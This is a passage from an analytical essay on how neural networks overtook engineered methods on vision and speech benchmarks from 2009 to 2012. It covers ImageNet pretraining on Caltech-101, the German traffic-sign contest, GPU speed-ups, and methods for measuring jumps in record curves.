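| Best earlier system, 2009 | 73.2% | 84.3% |
| Network pretrained on ImageNet | 83.8% | 86.5% |

With 30 labeled pictures per category, pretraining improved the same architecture by 40 points and moved it from last place to first. The pretrained network's lead over the best earlier system grew from 2.2 points with 30 labeled pictures per category to 10.6 points with 15.

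On Caltech-256, a larger collection of the same kind, the pretrained network needed only six pictures per category to beat the best competing method trained on 60. With 60 pictures per category, the network reached 74.2% accuracy and the competing method 55.2%.

This is less surprising given the number of adjustable weights. The 2012 contest winner had 60 million, so a network of that size has about 46 weights per ImageNet photograph but about 20,000 per training picture in Caltech-101. The pretrained network learns only its new output layer, with about 0.4 million weights, from Caltech-101. Its other weights come from training on ImageNet. Zeiler and Fergus also attached a linear classifier to different layers of the pretrained network. Accuracy on Caltech-101 rose from 44.8% with the first layer, about the same as a whole deep network trained on Caltech-101 alone, to 86.2% with the fifth.

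Zeiler and Fergus built their network for a million images, so 46.5% is a poor guide to what convolutional networks could do with 3,000. The much smaller network of 2009 had reached 64.7% when trained with labels alone. Compared with that result, the gain from ImageNet is about 22 points, which also includes four years of progress in design.

Zeiler and Fergus attribute the 84.3% to a 2009 system that combined sparse coding with spatial pyramids, but that system's own paper reported 73.2% with 30 pictures. The higher score probably belongs to another 2009 system, which combined several kernels, but the ranking is the same either way.

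### Why few labels can hide progress

A method with many weights usually gains more from extra examples than a method with few. Suppose the error rate, in percent, is a + b/√n, where n is the number of labelled images per category, a is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and b determines how much error limited data adds. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

| Method | Formula | 30 images per category | 5,000 images per category |
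|---|---|---|---|
| Designed features | 25 + 50/√n | 34.1% | 25.7% |
| Older network | 10 + 200/√n | 46.5% | 12.8% |
| Newer, larger network | 5 + 250/√n | 50.6% | 8.5% |

All three methods perform equally well at 100 images per category. With fewer images, the designed features do best, and the newer network does worse than the one it replaced. With more, the order reverses, and the newer network makes a third fewer errors than the older one. A group that judged networks by the smaller benchmark would conclude that they performed poorly and that newer designs were making them worse.

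The real results only partly follow this pattern. Learned filters did increasingly better than random ones on NORB as the number of labels grew, and ImageNet reversed the ranking on Caltech-101. But networks also improved a great deal on Caltech-101 between 2007 and 2009, so the benchmark could show some advances, though not those that depended on having more data.

### Were the designed features better at the time?

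The case for the designed systems is that they worked best with the data researchers had. In 2009, with 30 training pictures per category, a designed system could reach 84.3% accuracy and a convolutional network 65.5%. Nobody could download a network already trained on a million labelled photographs. SIFT features were designed by hand, so they did not have to be learned from so few pictures. On this view, the benchmark ranked the methods correctly, and the ranking changed later because more data became available.

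Zeiler and Fergus reply that the designed features also drew on outside images. For example, researchers had tuned the settings of HOG, another gradient histogram, on photographs of pedestrians. This is true, but choosing a few settings uses far less outside information than training millions of weights on 1.3 million labels. They argue more persuasively that their result casts doubt on benchmarks with fewer than 10,000 training images. Such a benchmark can help people choose a method for a small problem, but it is a poor basis for predicting which method will do best on a large one.

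However, a shortage of labels does not fully explain the convolutional networks' weak results. CIFAR-10 had over 160 times as many examples per category as Caltech-101, yet a single layer of k-means features still matched or beat the published networks for much of 2011. The early score of 20% on Caltech-101 was also partly due to the networks' design, since better operations between the layers raised it without any new data.

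Designed systems still won on some benchmarks after 2012. Zeiler and Fergus also tried their pretrained network on PASCAL, a set of photographs of full scenes, often with several objects. The network averaged 79.0% over 20 categories, against 82.2% for the best system in the 2012 PASCAL contest, and scored higher in only five. They had not adapted it to pictures with more than one object, and they thought a different error function might close the gap.

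## Handwriting and traffic-sign contests, 2009 to 2012

Researchers had the test answers for NORB, Caltech-101 and CIFAR-10, so they could run the test as often as they liked and publish only their best result. In a contest with a hidden test set, such as the Netflix Prize, the organisers keep the answers and score every team's predictions. This limits tuning on the test and leaves a record of the losing entries. But most contests happen only once, so each method gets a single score rather than a series of scores over time.

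Neural networks won several handwriting and traffic-sign contests between 2009 and 2012. Most of the winning entries came from Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, a research institute near Lugano, Switzerland.

### Connected handwriting and Chinese characters

The first wins came in 2009 at ICDAR, the main conference on document analysis, where recurrent networks by Graves and Schmidhuber won contests in reading Arabic, French and Farsi handwriting. A year earlier, the same kind of network had only matched the best engineered systems on TIMIT. Letters in connected handwriting run together, so a program cannot easily separate them before recognising them. The networks used the memory cells and "blank" label of the 2008 phone recogniser, so nobody had to mark where one letter ended and the next began. The phone recogniser processed its input in one direction, along time, but for images each hidden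 unit received the outputs of its neighbours both horizontally and vertically, and separate layers scanned the image from each of its four corners.

In 2011 convolutional networks from IDSIA won an ICDAR contest in recognising scanned Chinese characters. Cireşan and colleagues later reported results on a public collection from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has 3,755 different characters. A single network trained on the handwriting of 240 people and tested on that of 60 others had an error rate of 6.5%, compared with 10.01% for the best earlier method. For characters recorded as pen movements, they drew the movements as pictures. This discarded the order of the strokes, but the error rate was still lower, at 5.61% compared with 7.61%. All the earlier methods had first extracted features and then reduced their number, while the network worked directly on pixels.

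The network had only about 250 examples of each character, far fewer than the 5,000 per category in CIFAR-10. But the filters in its lower layers learned from all 939,000 training images, because different characters share the same kinds of strokes. The number of labeled examples per category therefore only partly indicates how well a network can learn.

### The German traffic-sign benchmark

Before 2011, traffic-sign results could not be compared from year to year, because each group tested on its own images, which were usually private. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) lists earlier systems, some of them containing neural networks, that mostly recognised between 92% and 97% of signs. In several studies it was unclear whether photographs of the same physical sign appeared in both the training and the test set, which would make the task much easier.

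Stallkamp's group at the Ruhr University in Bochum organised a contest to allow a fair comparison. They recorded about ten hours of video while driving through Germany by day and cut out the traffic signs. Driving slowly past a sign produces many nearly identical pictures, so they kept exactly 30 of each sign, spread evenly over the approach. They also dropped rare types of sign. This left 51,840 pictures of about 1,730 physical signs in 43 classes. They used half of the pictures for training and a quarter for each of two test rounds, keeping all 30 pictures of a sign in the same set.

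The organisers also supplied ready-made features for teams with no background in image processing. The most useful were histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which are similar to SIFT but cover the whole picture. The HOG 2 version scales each picture to 40 by 40 pixels and divides it into an 8 by 8 grid of cells. It sorts the brightness gradients in each cell into eight directions and groups the cells into overlapping blocks of four. There are 7 × 7 = 49 blocks, so each picture becomes a list of 49 × 4 × 8 = 1,568 numbers.

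### The online round of January 2011

The first round took place online over three days in January. Teams downloaded the test pictures, uploaded their answers and saw their scores at once on a public leaderboard. The organisers describe two weaknesses of this arrangement in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011). Teams could have labelled the test pictures by hand, and some submitted many slightly different versions of one system, which amounts to tuning on the test set. The organisers introduced a limit of ten submissions during the round.

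Institut für Neuroinformatik's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)* lists all the entries, about 180 from more than 20 teams.

| Entry in January | Correct |
|---|---|
| IDSIA, convolutional network plus a plain network on HOG features | 98.98% |
| Sermanet and LeCun, best convolutional network | 98.97% |
| People, on average | 98.81% |
| IDSIA, best entry with convolutional networks alone | 98.46% |
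| Best engineered entry, a support vector machine on HOG features | 97.88% |
| IDSIA, earliest convolutional network | 97.56% |
| Linear classifier on HOG 2 | 96.32% |
| Best convolutional network from a third team | 94.41% |

The winner led by one or two pictures out of 12,569. Its method was also partly engineered, because one model in its committee learned from hand-designed features. IDSIA explained that this model was weaker than the convolutional network but could correct some of the network's mistakes.

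Convolutional networks took the top places, but some networks ranked below other methods. A third team's network did worse than the organisers' linear classifier, and the best hand-engineered entry beat IDSIA's first attempt. If Sermanet, LeCun and IDSIA had not entered, a hand-engineered system would have won easily, and people would have taken the contest as evidence against neural networks.

### The final in August 2011

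The second round took place in August at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks in San Jose, California. The organisers had kept its 12,630 test pictures secret until then, which ruled out most tuning and hand-labelling. Teams could now also train on the January test pictures.

| System | Error rate, January | Error rate, August |
|---|---|---|
| IDSIA | 1.02% | 0.54% |
| Best single person | | 0.78% |
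| People, on average | 1.19% | 1.16% |
| Sermanet and LeCun, convolutional network | 1.03% | 1.69% |
| Best random forest | 4.95% | 3.86% |
| Linear classifier on HOG 2 | 3.68% | 4.32% |

Sermanet and LeCun's network passed the outputs of all its feature layers to the classifier, which therefore received fine local detail as well as the overall shape. They discarded colour and trained on five altered copies of each picture. The CAOR team's random forest had 500 decision trees. Each tree learned from a random part of the training set, chose among a few random HOG features at every branch, and had one vote.

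The linear classifier used linear discriminant analysis, which assumes that the features of every class form a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread and so separates classes with flat boundaries. Stallkamp and colleagues were struck by how well it did for a method that needs so little computation. Its success depended on the features. Its error rate was 6.82% with HOG 1, which differs from HOG 2 only in ignoring whether a gradient runs from dark to light or from light to dark. Including that information, as HOG 2 does, removed over a third of the errors.

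The August test was probably harder. The organisers ran the linear classifier on three sets of HOG features, and it did worse on all three than in January. IDSIA nevertheless cut its error rate almost in half.

### The winning committee

For the final, IDSIA dropped the networks trained on designed features and entered a committee of 25 convolutional networks, which the group called a multi-column network. Each column worked as follows:

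1. The program cropped the picture to the sign and scaled it to 48 by 48 pixels in three colours.
2. A convolutional layer applied 100 filters of 7 by 7 pixels. Two later convolutional layers had 150 and 250 filters of 4 by 4.
3. A max-pooling layer followed each of these and kept only the largest response in every block of 2 by 2. If a block holds the responses 8, 0, 0 and 0, max pooling gives 8 and averaging gives 2, so a single strong response survives.
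4. A layer of 300 ordinary units and an output layer with one unit per class made the decision.

Each column had about 1.5 million weights, and the committee about 39 million. As in the group's work on digits, a program made new versions of the pictures before every training pass, here by shifting, rotating and rescaling them.

The columns differed in their starting weights and in the preprocessing of their input images. Five columns used the original images, and each of four contrast adjustments was used for five more. The first adjustment stretched the brightness values over the full range, the second evened out their distribution over the whole image, the third did the same within small tiles, and the fourth, inspired by Sermanet and LeCun's January entry, sharpened edges. The committee averaged the outputs of all 25 columns.

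The committee misread 68 pictures, and its second choice was correct for over 80% of them. Cireşan and colleagues report that the error rate falls to 0.24% if the system gives no answer for the 1% of pictures where its confidence is lowest. This would be useful in a car, but they chose the cut-off by looking at the test results, so the cut-off might work less well on new signs.

Unsupervised pretraining played no part in the win. The components were mostly familiar from MNIST, and IDSIA applied them on a larger scale.

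### What the human comparison covers

In January, 36 people each classified 350 of the test pictures by clicking on one of 43 buttons. The organisers' 2011 paper gives their accuracy as 99.81%, but this must be a misprint for the leaderboard's 98.81%, because the same table ranks people below an entry with 98.97%. The program moved to the next picture after every click, and some participants said they had double-clicked by accident. The organisers therefore changed the program for August, and added an enlarged version of each picture with stronger contrast. In August, 32 people classified 400 pictures each, with an average error rate of 1.16%.

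An average mixes careful and careless people, so the organisers also looked for a strong individual. They gave eight people the same 500 pictures and asked the best of them to classify the whole test set over several sessions. This person's error rate was 0.78%.

Cireşan and colleagues write that their system "outperforms humans by a factor of two". The average person did make 2.1 times as many errors as the system, but the best individual made only about 1.4 times as many.

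The committee's lead also came from speed-limit signs, which make up about a third of the test pictures. On these, the committee had an error rate of 0.53%, or roughly 22 errors, and the best individual 1.68%, or roughly 70. On all the other signs, the best individual made about 28 errors and the committee about 46. People struggled with small, blurred pictures in which a 3 could be an 8, and the best individual made no mistakes on signs larger than 45 pixels. The committee failed on some pictures that people find easy, such as signs with graffiti, reflections or too much light.

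The contest tested whether systems could name signs that somebody had already found and cut out, not whether they could find signs in a street scene. The committee was better than people at this task, mostly because it was better at reading blurred digits. The people tested had less information than drivers, who see a sign for several seconds and know what kind of road they are on. They also had less information than the people who supplied the correct answers, who worked from the full camera images.

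### How large the margins were

Stallkamp and colleagues compared the systems with McNemar's test, a paired test. The committee's lead over the best individual had a p-value of 0.014, so if the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about once in 73 tests. The p-value and the two error counts imply that the committee and the best individual shared only about 5 to 15 errors. A committee that included both might have done considerably better than either.

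But the test assumes that the pictures are independent, and the 12,630 pictures show only 421 physical signs. One overexposed sign caused more than 15% of the committee's errors. The gap between the committee and the best individual was about 30 pictures, the number that each sign contributes, so replacing a single sign could have closed it.

If all the pictures were independent, the committee's error rate would have a standard error of roughly 0.07 percentage points. If the 30 pictures of a sign were always all classified correctly or all misclassified, the test would in effect hold 421 cases, and the standard error would be roughly 0.36 points. The actual standard error lies between these two figures. Even if the test is treated as 421 cases, the committee's lead of 3.3 points over the random forest is more than three times the standard error of the difference. Its lead of 1.15 points over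 Sermanet and LeCun would be only about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference, though a paired comparison could be more precise.

The committee made 86% fewer errors than the random forest, the best engineered entry in the final, but this overstates the gap between the two kinds of method. January's best engineered entry had an error rate of 2.12%, though on a test that was probably easier, and its team was not among the three best in August. The committee's error rate was 75% lower than that. Engineered methods also continued to improve. A later entry on the final's leaderboard, kept by the Institut für Neuroinformatik, got 98.97% correct using COSFIRE filters, which a program sets up from example patterns without training a network. That beats Sermanet and LeCun's 2011 network, but the error rate is still almost twice the winner's.

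The committee made 68% fewer errors than Sermanet and LeCun's network, the other neural entry. Averaging 25 networks probably accounts for much of the difference. In January, IDSIA's best entry without designed features had an error rate of 1.54%, worse than Sermanet and LeCun's 1.03%. A single network later reached 0.29% on the same test.

### One contest and the neural curve

The German traffic-sign contest shows that neural networks had overtaken other methods on this task by January 2011, but a contest held only once cannot show whether they improved gradually or suddenly. They might have been ahead for years. Earlier studies used different pictures, so it is impossible to tell from their published scores.

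The two rounds do not show a trend for the whole field either. In the seven months between them, IDSIA's error rate fell by 47% while Sermanet and LeCun's rose by 64%, and both changes reflect what each team decided to enter. The January list is more informative because it shows convolutional networks ranging from 90% to 99% correct, with the best engineered entries inside that range. This looks more like a method overtaking its rivals one team at a time than like a single invention.

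Similar networks won two contests on microscope images in 2012, which matters because cells, unlike traffic signs, have no standard design. One contest involved tracing the membranes of nerve cells, and the other involved finding dividing cells in breast-cancer tissue. In both, the network classified each pixel using a small window of the image centered on it.

### The dispute over credit

Schmidhuber, who led the winning group, holds that these wins, and the traffic-sign final in particular, began the convolutional network revolution. LeCun, whose team came second on traffic signs, co-wrote the 2015 review that dates the change to ImageNet, so neither account is neutral.

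The dates support Schmidhuber's claim to priority. By August 2011 his group had trained convolutional networks on graphics cards, without pretraining and with altered copies of the training images, and had beaten every entry that used hand-engineered features in a contest whose test answers were hidden. The 2012 ImageNet network was trained in the same general way and made 37% fewer errors than the runner-up, a smaller relative lead than Schmidhuber's group had in its contest.

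Those who credit ImageNet point to its scale. Its training set had about 30 times as many pictures as that of the traffic-sign contest, which had about 39,000 pictures of only some 1,300 physical signs. Traffic signs are also designed to be easy to tell apart, and a linear classifier already recognised almost 96% of them. A vision researcher in 2011 could reasonably have concluded that networks were good at flat, standardised symbols such as digits, characters and signs, but doubted that they would work on photographs of dogs or furniture. Results on ImageNet removed that doubt for many people.

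Schmidhuber's argument is about who got there first and the other side's is about what persuaded the field, so both can be right. For the neural curve, being first matters more than persuading the field. Convolutional networks beat engineered methods on outdoor photographs of traffic signs more than a year and a half before the 2012 ImageNet contest, whichever group deserves the credit.

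## What drove the gains: hardware, training data and training methods

By 2011 neural networks had beaten engineered methods on several benchmarks, but the winning teams had changed many things at once. They used graphics cards, trained on altered copies of their images and averaged the outputs of many networks. The curve of neural network results may contain a real jump if most of the gain came from switching to much faster hardware, but it should be smoother if most came from many small improvements in method.

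### Graphics cards, 2005 to 2011

A graphics card, or GPU, has many simple processors that do the same arithmetic on different numbers at once. This suits neural networks because most of the work in each layer is one large multiplication of inputs by weights. Schmidhuber lists a network that ran on a graphics card in 2004.

Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, trained a plain network on MNIST with a type of graphics card that cost $200 to $500. Programmers at the time had to express calculations as drawing operations, so the card drew triangles whose pixel values were the outputs of the network's units. With 1,000 hidden units, the card trained the network 3.3 times as fast as the group's basic code on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. But Intel's library of matrix routines made the Pentium 2.2 times as fast, so the card was only about 1.5 times as fast as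 good processor code. With 200 hidden units, the Pentium with Intel's library was faster than the card.

A year later, *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006) reported similar results for convolutional networks. A graphics card made them 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast, and a matrix library on an ordinary processor made them 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast.

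Graphics cards became much easier to program in 2007, when Nvidia released CUDA, a general-purpose language for them. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) trained restricted Boltzmann machines on a graphics card up to 72.6 times as fast as on a dual-core processor with an optimised library. Training a deep belief network with 100 million weights took about a day instead of several weeks. The largest earlier one they list had 3.8 million weights. The IDSIA group used graphics cards to train plain networks in 2010 and convolutional networks in 2011. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) describes the convolutional networks.

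| Year | Source | Compared with | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Steinkraus and colleagues | 3 GHz Pentium 4, Intel's library | about 1.5 |
| 2006 | Chellapilla and colleagues | processor with a matrix library | about 1.3 |
| 2009 | Raina and colleagues | two 3.16 GHz cores, optimised library | 12.9 to 72.6 |
| 2010 | Cireşan and colleagues | 2.66 GHz Core 2 Quad | 40 |
| 2011 | Cireşan and colleagues | 2.66 GHz Core i7, optimised by the compiler | 10 to 60 |

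The speed-up depends heavily on the size of the network. Raina and colleagues measured their lowest speed-up on a model with 0.6 million weights and their highest on one with 45 million. For networks in which each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image, the speed-up was about tenfold.

### A step worth eight to eleven years

A 40-fold speed-up equals 5.3 doublings (log₂ 40). If computers double in speed every 18 to 24 months, a group could gain eight to eleven years of hardware progress by buying a graphics card and rewriting its program. This is a serious objection to the idea that neural networks improved smoothly. Cireşan and colleagues suggest that hardware progress may matter more than advances in algorithms. Their best plain network of 2010 trained for 114.5 hours, and would have taken about half a year without the card.

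One reply is that the step was less sudden than it looks. The speed advantage of graphics cards over good processor code grew from about 1.5 times in 2005 to about 40 times in 2010, and different groups switched in different years. The cards also made up for slow progress in processors. Cireşan and colleagues say that processor cores in 1998 were at least 20 times slower than in 2010, which is only 4.3 doublings in twelve years. Adding the graphics card raises the gain to a factor of 800, or 9.6 doublings, while the usual rule predicts six to eight. Over the whole period, the card therefore put researchers about two to four doublings ahead of the rule, rather than five.

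The other reply is that errors fall slowly as computing power rises. A common approximation is

E = k · C^(−a),

where E is the error rate, C is the amount of computing used in training, and k and a are constants. In the 2010 experiment on digits, 4.9 times as much training time went with a fall in error from 0.49% to 0.35%, which gives a = 0.21. At that rate, 40 times the computing power would cut the error rate by 54%. The estimate is rough, because it rests on 49 and 35 misread digits. Within one standard error, the cut could be anything from about a quarter to almost three quarters.

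A 54% cut would still be a jump if it came all at once. Something close to that happened for plain networks, whose best error rate on MNIST halved between 2003 and 2010 with no published steps in between. Spread over the five years from 2005 to 2010, the cut would be about 14% a year, not far from the 11% a year by which neural networks improved on MNIST between 1998 and 2003. So the reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. The overall record hardly changed in 2010 because convolutional networks had already reached an error rate of 0.4%.

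Speed alone did not guarantee high accuracy. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*, Krizhevsky (2009) used a GPU to run a small network's convolutions 125 to 150 times as fast as a 2.4 GHz CPU. The network trained in 20 minutes and classified 58% of his test photographs correctly, but the best of his other methods reached about 65%.

### More images or a larger network

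The 2011 experiments by Cireşan and colleagues on CIFAR-10 allow a comparison of the gains from data and from computing power. Shifting the training images cut one network's error rate from 28.87% to 20.26% and made each pass through the data only a fifth longer. Tripling the number of filters in each layer then made each pass 4.8 times as long but lowered the error rate only to 19.51%. Using four times the original number of filters brought no further improvement.

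If the same rate held, 40 times the computing power would remove less than a tenth of the errors on CIFAR-10, compared with half on MNIST. This is probably because the MNIST program could stretch, rotate and warp each digit in endless ways, so a larger network always had new examples to learn from. Shifting photographs adds much less variety. How much a graphics card helped therefore depended on how much training data a group had or could make.

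On NORB, the photographs of toys, the group tried shifting the images and adding fixed, hand-designed filters that pick out contrast. They tested each change alone and both together. The table gives average error rates over 50 to 100 training runs.

| | Original images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Without contrast filters | 7.86% | 4.71% |
| With contrast filters | 3.94% | 2.53% |

The credit each change deserves depends on which is applied first. Shifting removes 3.15 percentage points of error if it is applied first, but only 1.41 if the filters are already in place. A Shapley value averages a change's contribution over all possible orders. Shifting gets (3.15 + 1.41)/2 = 2.28 points, or 43% of the total gain, and the filters get 3.05 points, or 57%, so more than half of the gain for this learned method came from an engineered feature. NORB is unusual in this, since such filters did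 little or nothing for MNIST and made results on CIFAR-10 slightly worse.

### Dividing progress on ImageNet

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used Shapley values to divide progress on ImageNet between computing power, data and algorithms. They fitted results from many published networks to the model

P = σ(C) · σ(D),

where P is the share of photographs that a network classifies correctly and σ is the logistic sigmoid. C rises with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, and D with the logarithm of the number of training images. Both also change with the year of publication, which stands for better algorithms. Because the model multiplies the two terms, a shortage of either computing power or data limits the result.

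| Comparison | Algorithms | Computing power | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none added |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |

AlexNet won the 2012 contest, ResNet-50 is a later convolutional network, and ViT-e is a much larger Transformer for images. Algorithms mattered most in the early comparisons, mainly by making better use of the same computing power. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

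All the comparisons start in 2012 or later, so they do not show how much hardware, training data and training methods each contributed to the earlier gains. The model does give a second estimate of how slowly errors fall as computing power grows. Its value for a is 0.154, so 40 times the computing power would remove about 43% of the errors due to limited computing (range 24% to 57%). That agrees reasonably well with the rough figure for MNIST.

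### The 1989 digit network with modern methods

Erdil and Besiroglu also describe a 2022 experiment in which Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a convolutional network for handwritten digits that LeCun and colleagues had published in 1989. He added modern techniques one after another, including rectified linear units, dropout (which switches off random units during training so that the network does not rely too much on any of them) and AdamW, a newer procedure for adjusting the weights. The error rate fell by more than half with no additional data or computing power.

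This is good evidence that better methods alone could have improved early networks a great deal. It is weaker evidence about what did improve them before 2012, because these three techniques spread only at the end of the period or after it. Karpathy also knew in advance which techniques work, whereas researchers in the 1990s would have had to find them by trial and error on slow machines. Faster hardware may have helped researchers discover methods as well as run them.

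Not every modern method helped. A miniature Transformer for images performed poorly when Karpathy limited it to the computing power of the 1989 network.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

The Transformer's failure suggests that some advances might barely show up on small benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates two kinds of algorithmic progress. If a system's capability is b + k · log F, where F is the computing used to train it, an advance that raises b helps equally at every scale, while one that raises k helps more as F grows. For example, raising k from 1 to 1.5 adds 1 to capability when log F is 2, but 3 when log F is 6.

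Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this for language models. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components from small models and measured how much more computing the models then needed to reach the same score. Together, the components they tested made training less than 10 times as efficient.

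They then compared Transformers with long short-term memory networks, the design behind the 2008 phone recogniser, at several sizes. The older design needed 7.9 times as much computing as Transformers to reach an easy target, 29 times as much to reach a harder one, and about 77 times as much at the scale of 2017. By their reconstruction, 88% of the gain, measured in logarithms, came from switching to Transformers and from balancing model size and data better, and the value of both depends on scale.

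The models in these tests had at most 29 million weights, so the larger figures are extrapolations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), however, describes it as conclusively shown that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large scales. It also describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only with enough computing power to use them.

None of this work covers the years before 2012. If the pattern held then too, small benchmarks would have understated some advances, as Caltech-101 did. The smooth neural curves might also reflect steady improvements in computers rather than a steady supply of ideas, an explanation that Gundlach and colleagues consider for recent language models. The switch to graphics cards would then matter more than the calculation for a fixed method suggests, because it would have made some methods worthwhile for the first time.

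### Causes case by case

The causes are hardest to separate for TIMIT. The 2009 phone recogniser combined a deep network, pretraining and a graphics card, and no experiment removed them one at a time. Wider layers hardly improved the results, but the speed of the card probably helped. One pass of backpropagation took 13 minutes in Mohamed and colleagues' largest network. Two connected layers of 2,048 units have 4.2 million weights between them, and Raina and colleagues measured a 16-fold speed-up from a graphics card for a restricted Boltzmann machine of that size. Without the card, each pass might therefore have taken three and a half hours, which is slow but possible for a single network, though not for the dozens that the group compared.

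Slow hardware gave simple language models an advantage. Raina and colleagues cite studies in which simple models beat more complex ones because researchers could train the simple models on far more text.

The final table lists the change that most directly improved each result. Confidence is high where an experiment changed only one thing and low where several changes came together. Faster hardware is the main cause in only one row, but it also made other changes practical, such as averaging 35 networks.

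| Case | Improvement | Main cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network, 2003 | 0.6% to 0.4% error | Elastic distortion | High |
| MNIST, plain networks, 2003 to 2010 | 0.7% to 0.35% error | Graphics cards, which allowed larger networks | Fairly high: in 2011, networks with a single layer of 800 units still had 0.62% to 0.72% |
| MNIST, record, 2003 to 2012 | 0.4% to 0.23% error | Averaging networks | High: single networks averaged 0.44% |
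| Netflix, matrix factorisation | 0.9054 to 0.8886 RMSE | Human knowledge about dates and rating habits | High |
| TIMIT, 2008 to 2010 | 24.6% to 20.5% error | Depth, pretraining and graphics cards together | Low |
| Penn Treebank, designs of 2003 to 2011 | 141.8 to 102.1 perplexity | Averaging networks, then recurrence | Medium: different groups and programs |
| Caltech-101, to 2009 | 20% to 64.7% accuracy | Better operations between layers | Fairly high |
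| Caltech-101, 2009 to 2013 | 64.7% to 86.5% accuracy | Labelled photographs from ImageNet | Fairly high: a similar network without them reached 46.5% |
| NORB, 2011 | 7.86% to 2.53% error | Designed contrast filters, then shifted images | High |
| CIFAR-10, 2011 | 28.87% to 20.26% error | Shifted images | High |
| CIFAR-10, 2012 | 17.42% to 11.21% error | Averaging networks | High |
| Traffic signs, final of 2011 | 0.54% error, against 3.86% for the best engineered entry | Learned features, altered images and averaging together | Low: a single contest |

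## Rebuilding record curves and measuring jumps on them

How sudden an improvement looks depends on which earlier results people compare it with. On TIMIT, defensible choices of earlier results put the 2009 gain anywhere from 35 years' worth of progress to no jump at all.

### From scattered papers to two curves

Rebuilding a record curve takes seven steps:

1. Fix the test set and the scoring rule. Leave out results obtained under other conditions, unless someone has measured how much the conditions matter.
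2. Date every result in the same way, for example by publication. If a source gives only a range of years, use the last.
3. For each year, write down the best score of every kind of method, including scores that set no record.
4. Draw the record curve and the neural curve separately.
5. Choose a scale: the raw error rate, its logarithm or its reciprocal.
6. Estimate how fast the curve was improving before the result in question.
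7. Divide the new gain by that yearly rate, and subtract the years that passed since the previous result.

The last two steps follow AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which covers technologies from cotton gins to explosives.

Aviation shows why the curves should be separate. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909. It was therefore only about six years ahead of ships, but it could not cross an ocean. Planes then improved in both speed and range, and the first to cross the Atlantic nonstop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, concludes that years of steady improvement in planes probably showed up in the transatlantic record all at once. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) scores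 the flight as a 351-year jump in the record for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic. A separate curve for planes would have made the jump predictable.

The choice of scale can matter just as much. In raw error, a fall from 30% to 25% counts the same as one from 6% to 1%. On a logarithmic scale, every halving counts equally. The reciprocal is the number of cases per error, so halving a 20% error rate raises it from 5 to 10, and halving it again raises it twice as much, from 10 to 20. AI Impacts prefers the logarithm or the reciprocal for ImageNet, because halving a 2% error rate should be harder than getting from 50% to 49%. In an extreme case from shipbuilding, Grace puts the giant steamship *Great Eastern* about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

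AI Impacts calculates the earlier rate by dividing the total progress between two earlier results by the number of years between them, rather than fitting a line to all the points. A researcher decides where the trend begins. AI Impacts keeps using the old trend after a single large gain, but treats the faster pace as the new trend after two in a row.

### Jumps in years

If x is the score on the chosen scale, t the date and r the earlier rate of progress per year, the size of a jump is

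(x_new − x_old)/r − (t_new − t_old).

Suppose a technology has been gaining two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new machine now reaches 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large.

ImageNet's winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012. At the earlier rate of 2.4 points a year, the 9.4-point drop in 2012 would have taken 3.9 years. It took one year, so the 2012 result is a jump of 2.9 years.

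On TIMIT's core test set, the record fell from 26.1% in 1994 to 24.4% in 1998 and then stood still until 2009, when the deep belief network reached 23.0%. Averaged over the 15 years to 2009, the earlier fall was 0.11 points a year, which makes the gain of 1.4 points worth about 12 years. But that simple calculation subtracts nothing for the time that passed. With AI Impacts' formula, the answer depends on whether the years of standstill count as results:

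- If someone reads off the record every year, as the ImageNet contest did, the previous result is 24.4% in 2008. The earlier rate is 1.7/14 = 0.12 points a year, and the jump is 10.5 years.
- If only new records count, the previous result is from 1998. The earlier rate is 1.7/4 = 0.43 points a year, and the jump is 1.4/0.425 − 11 = −7.7 years. The network was almost eight years behind the trend.

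AI Impacts intends something like the calculation that uses only new records. If nothing improves for a hundred years and then all the expected progress arrives at once, AI Impacts would not count this as a discontinuity.

| Scale | ImageNet 2012 | TIMIT 2009, record read yearly | TIMIT 2009, new records only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 2.9 years | 10.5 years | −7.7 years |
| Logarithm | 4.1 years | 11.3 years | −7.5 years |
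| Reciprocal | 5.7 years | 12.1 years | −7.3 years |

The scale matters more for ImageNet because its error rate changed so much. Over TIMIT's narrow range all three scales are nearly straight lines.

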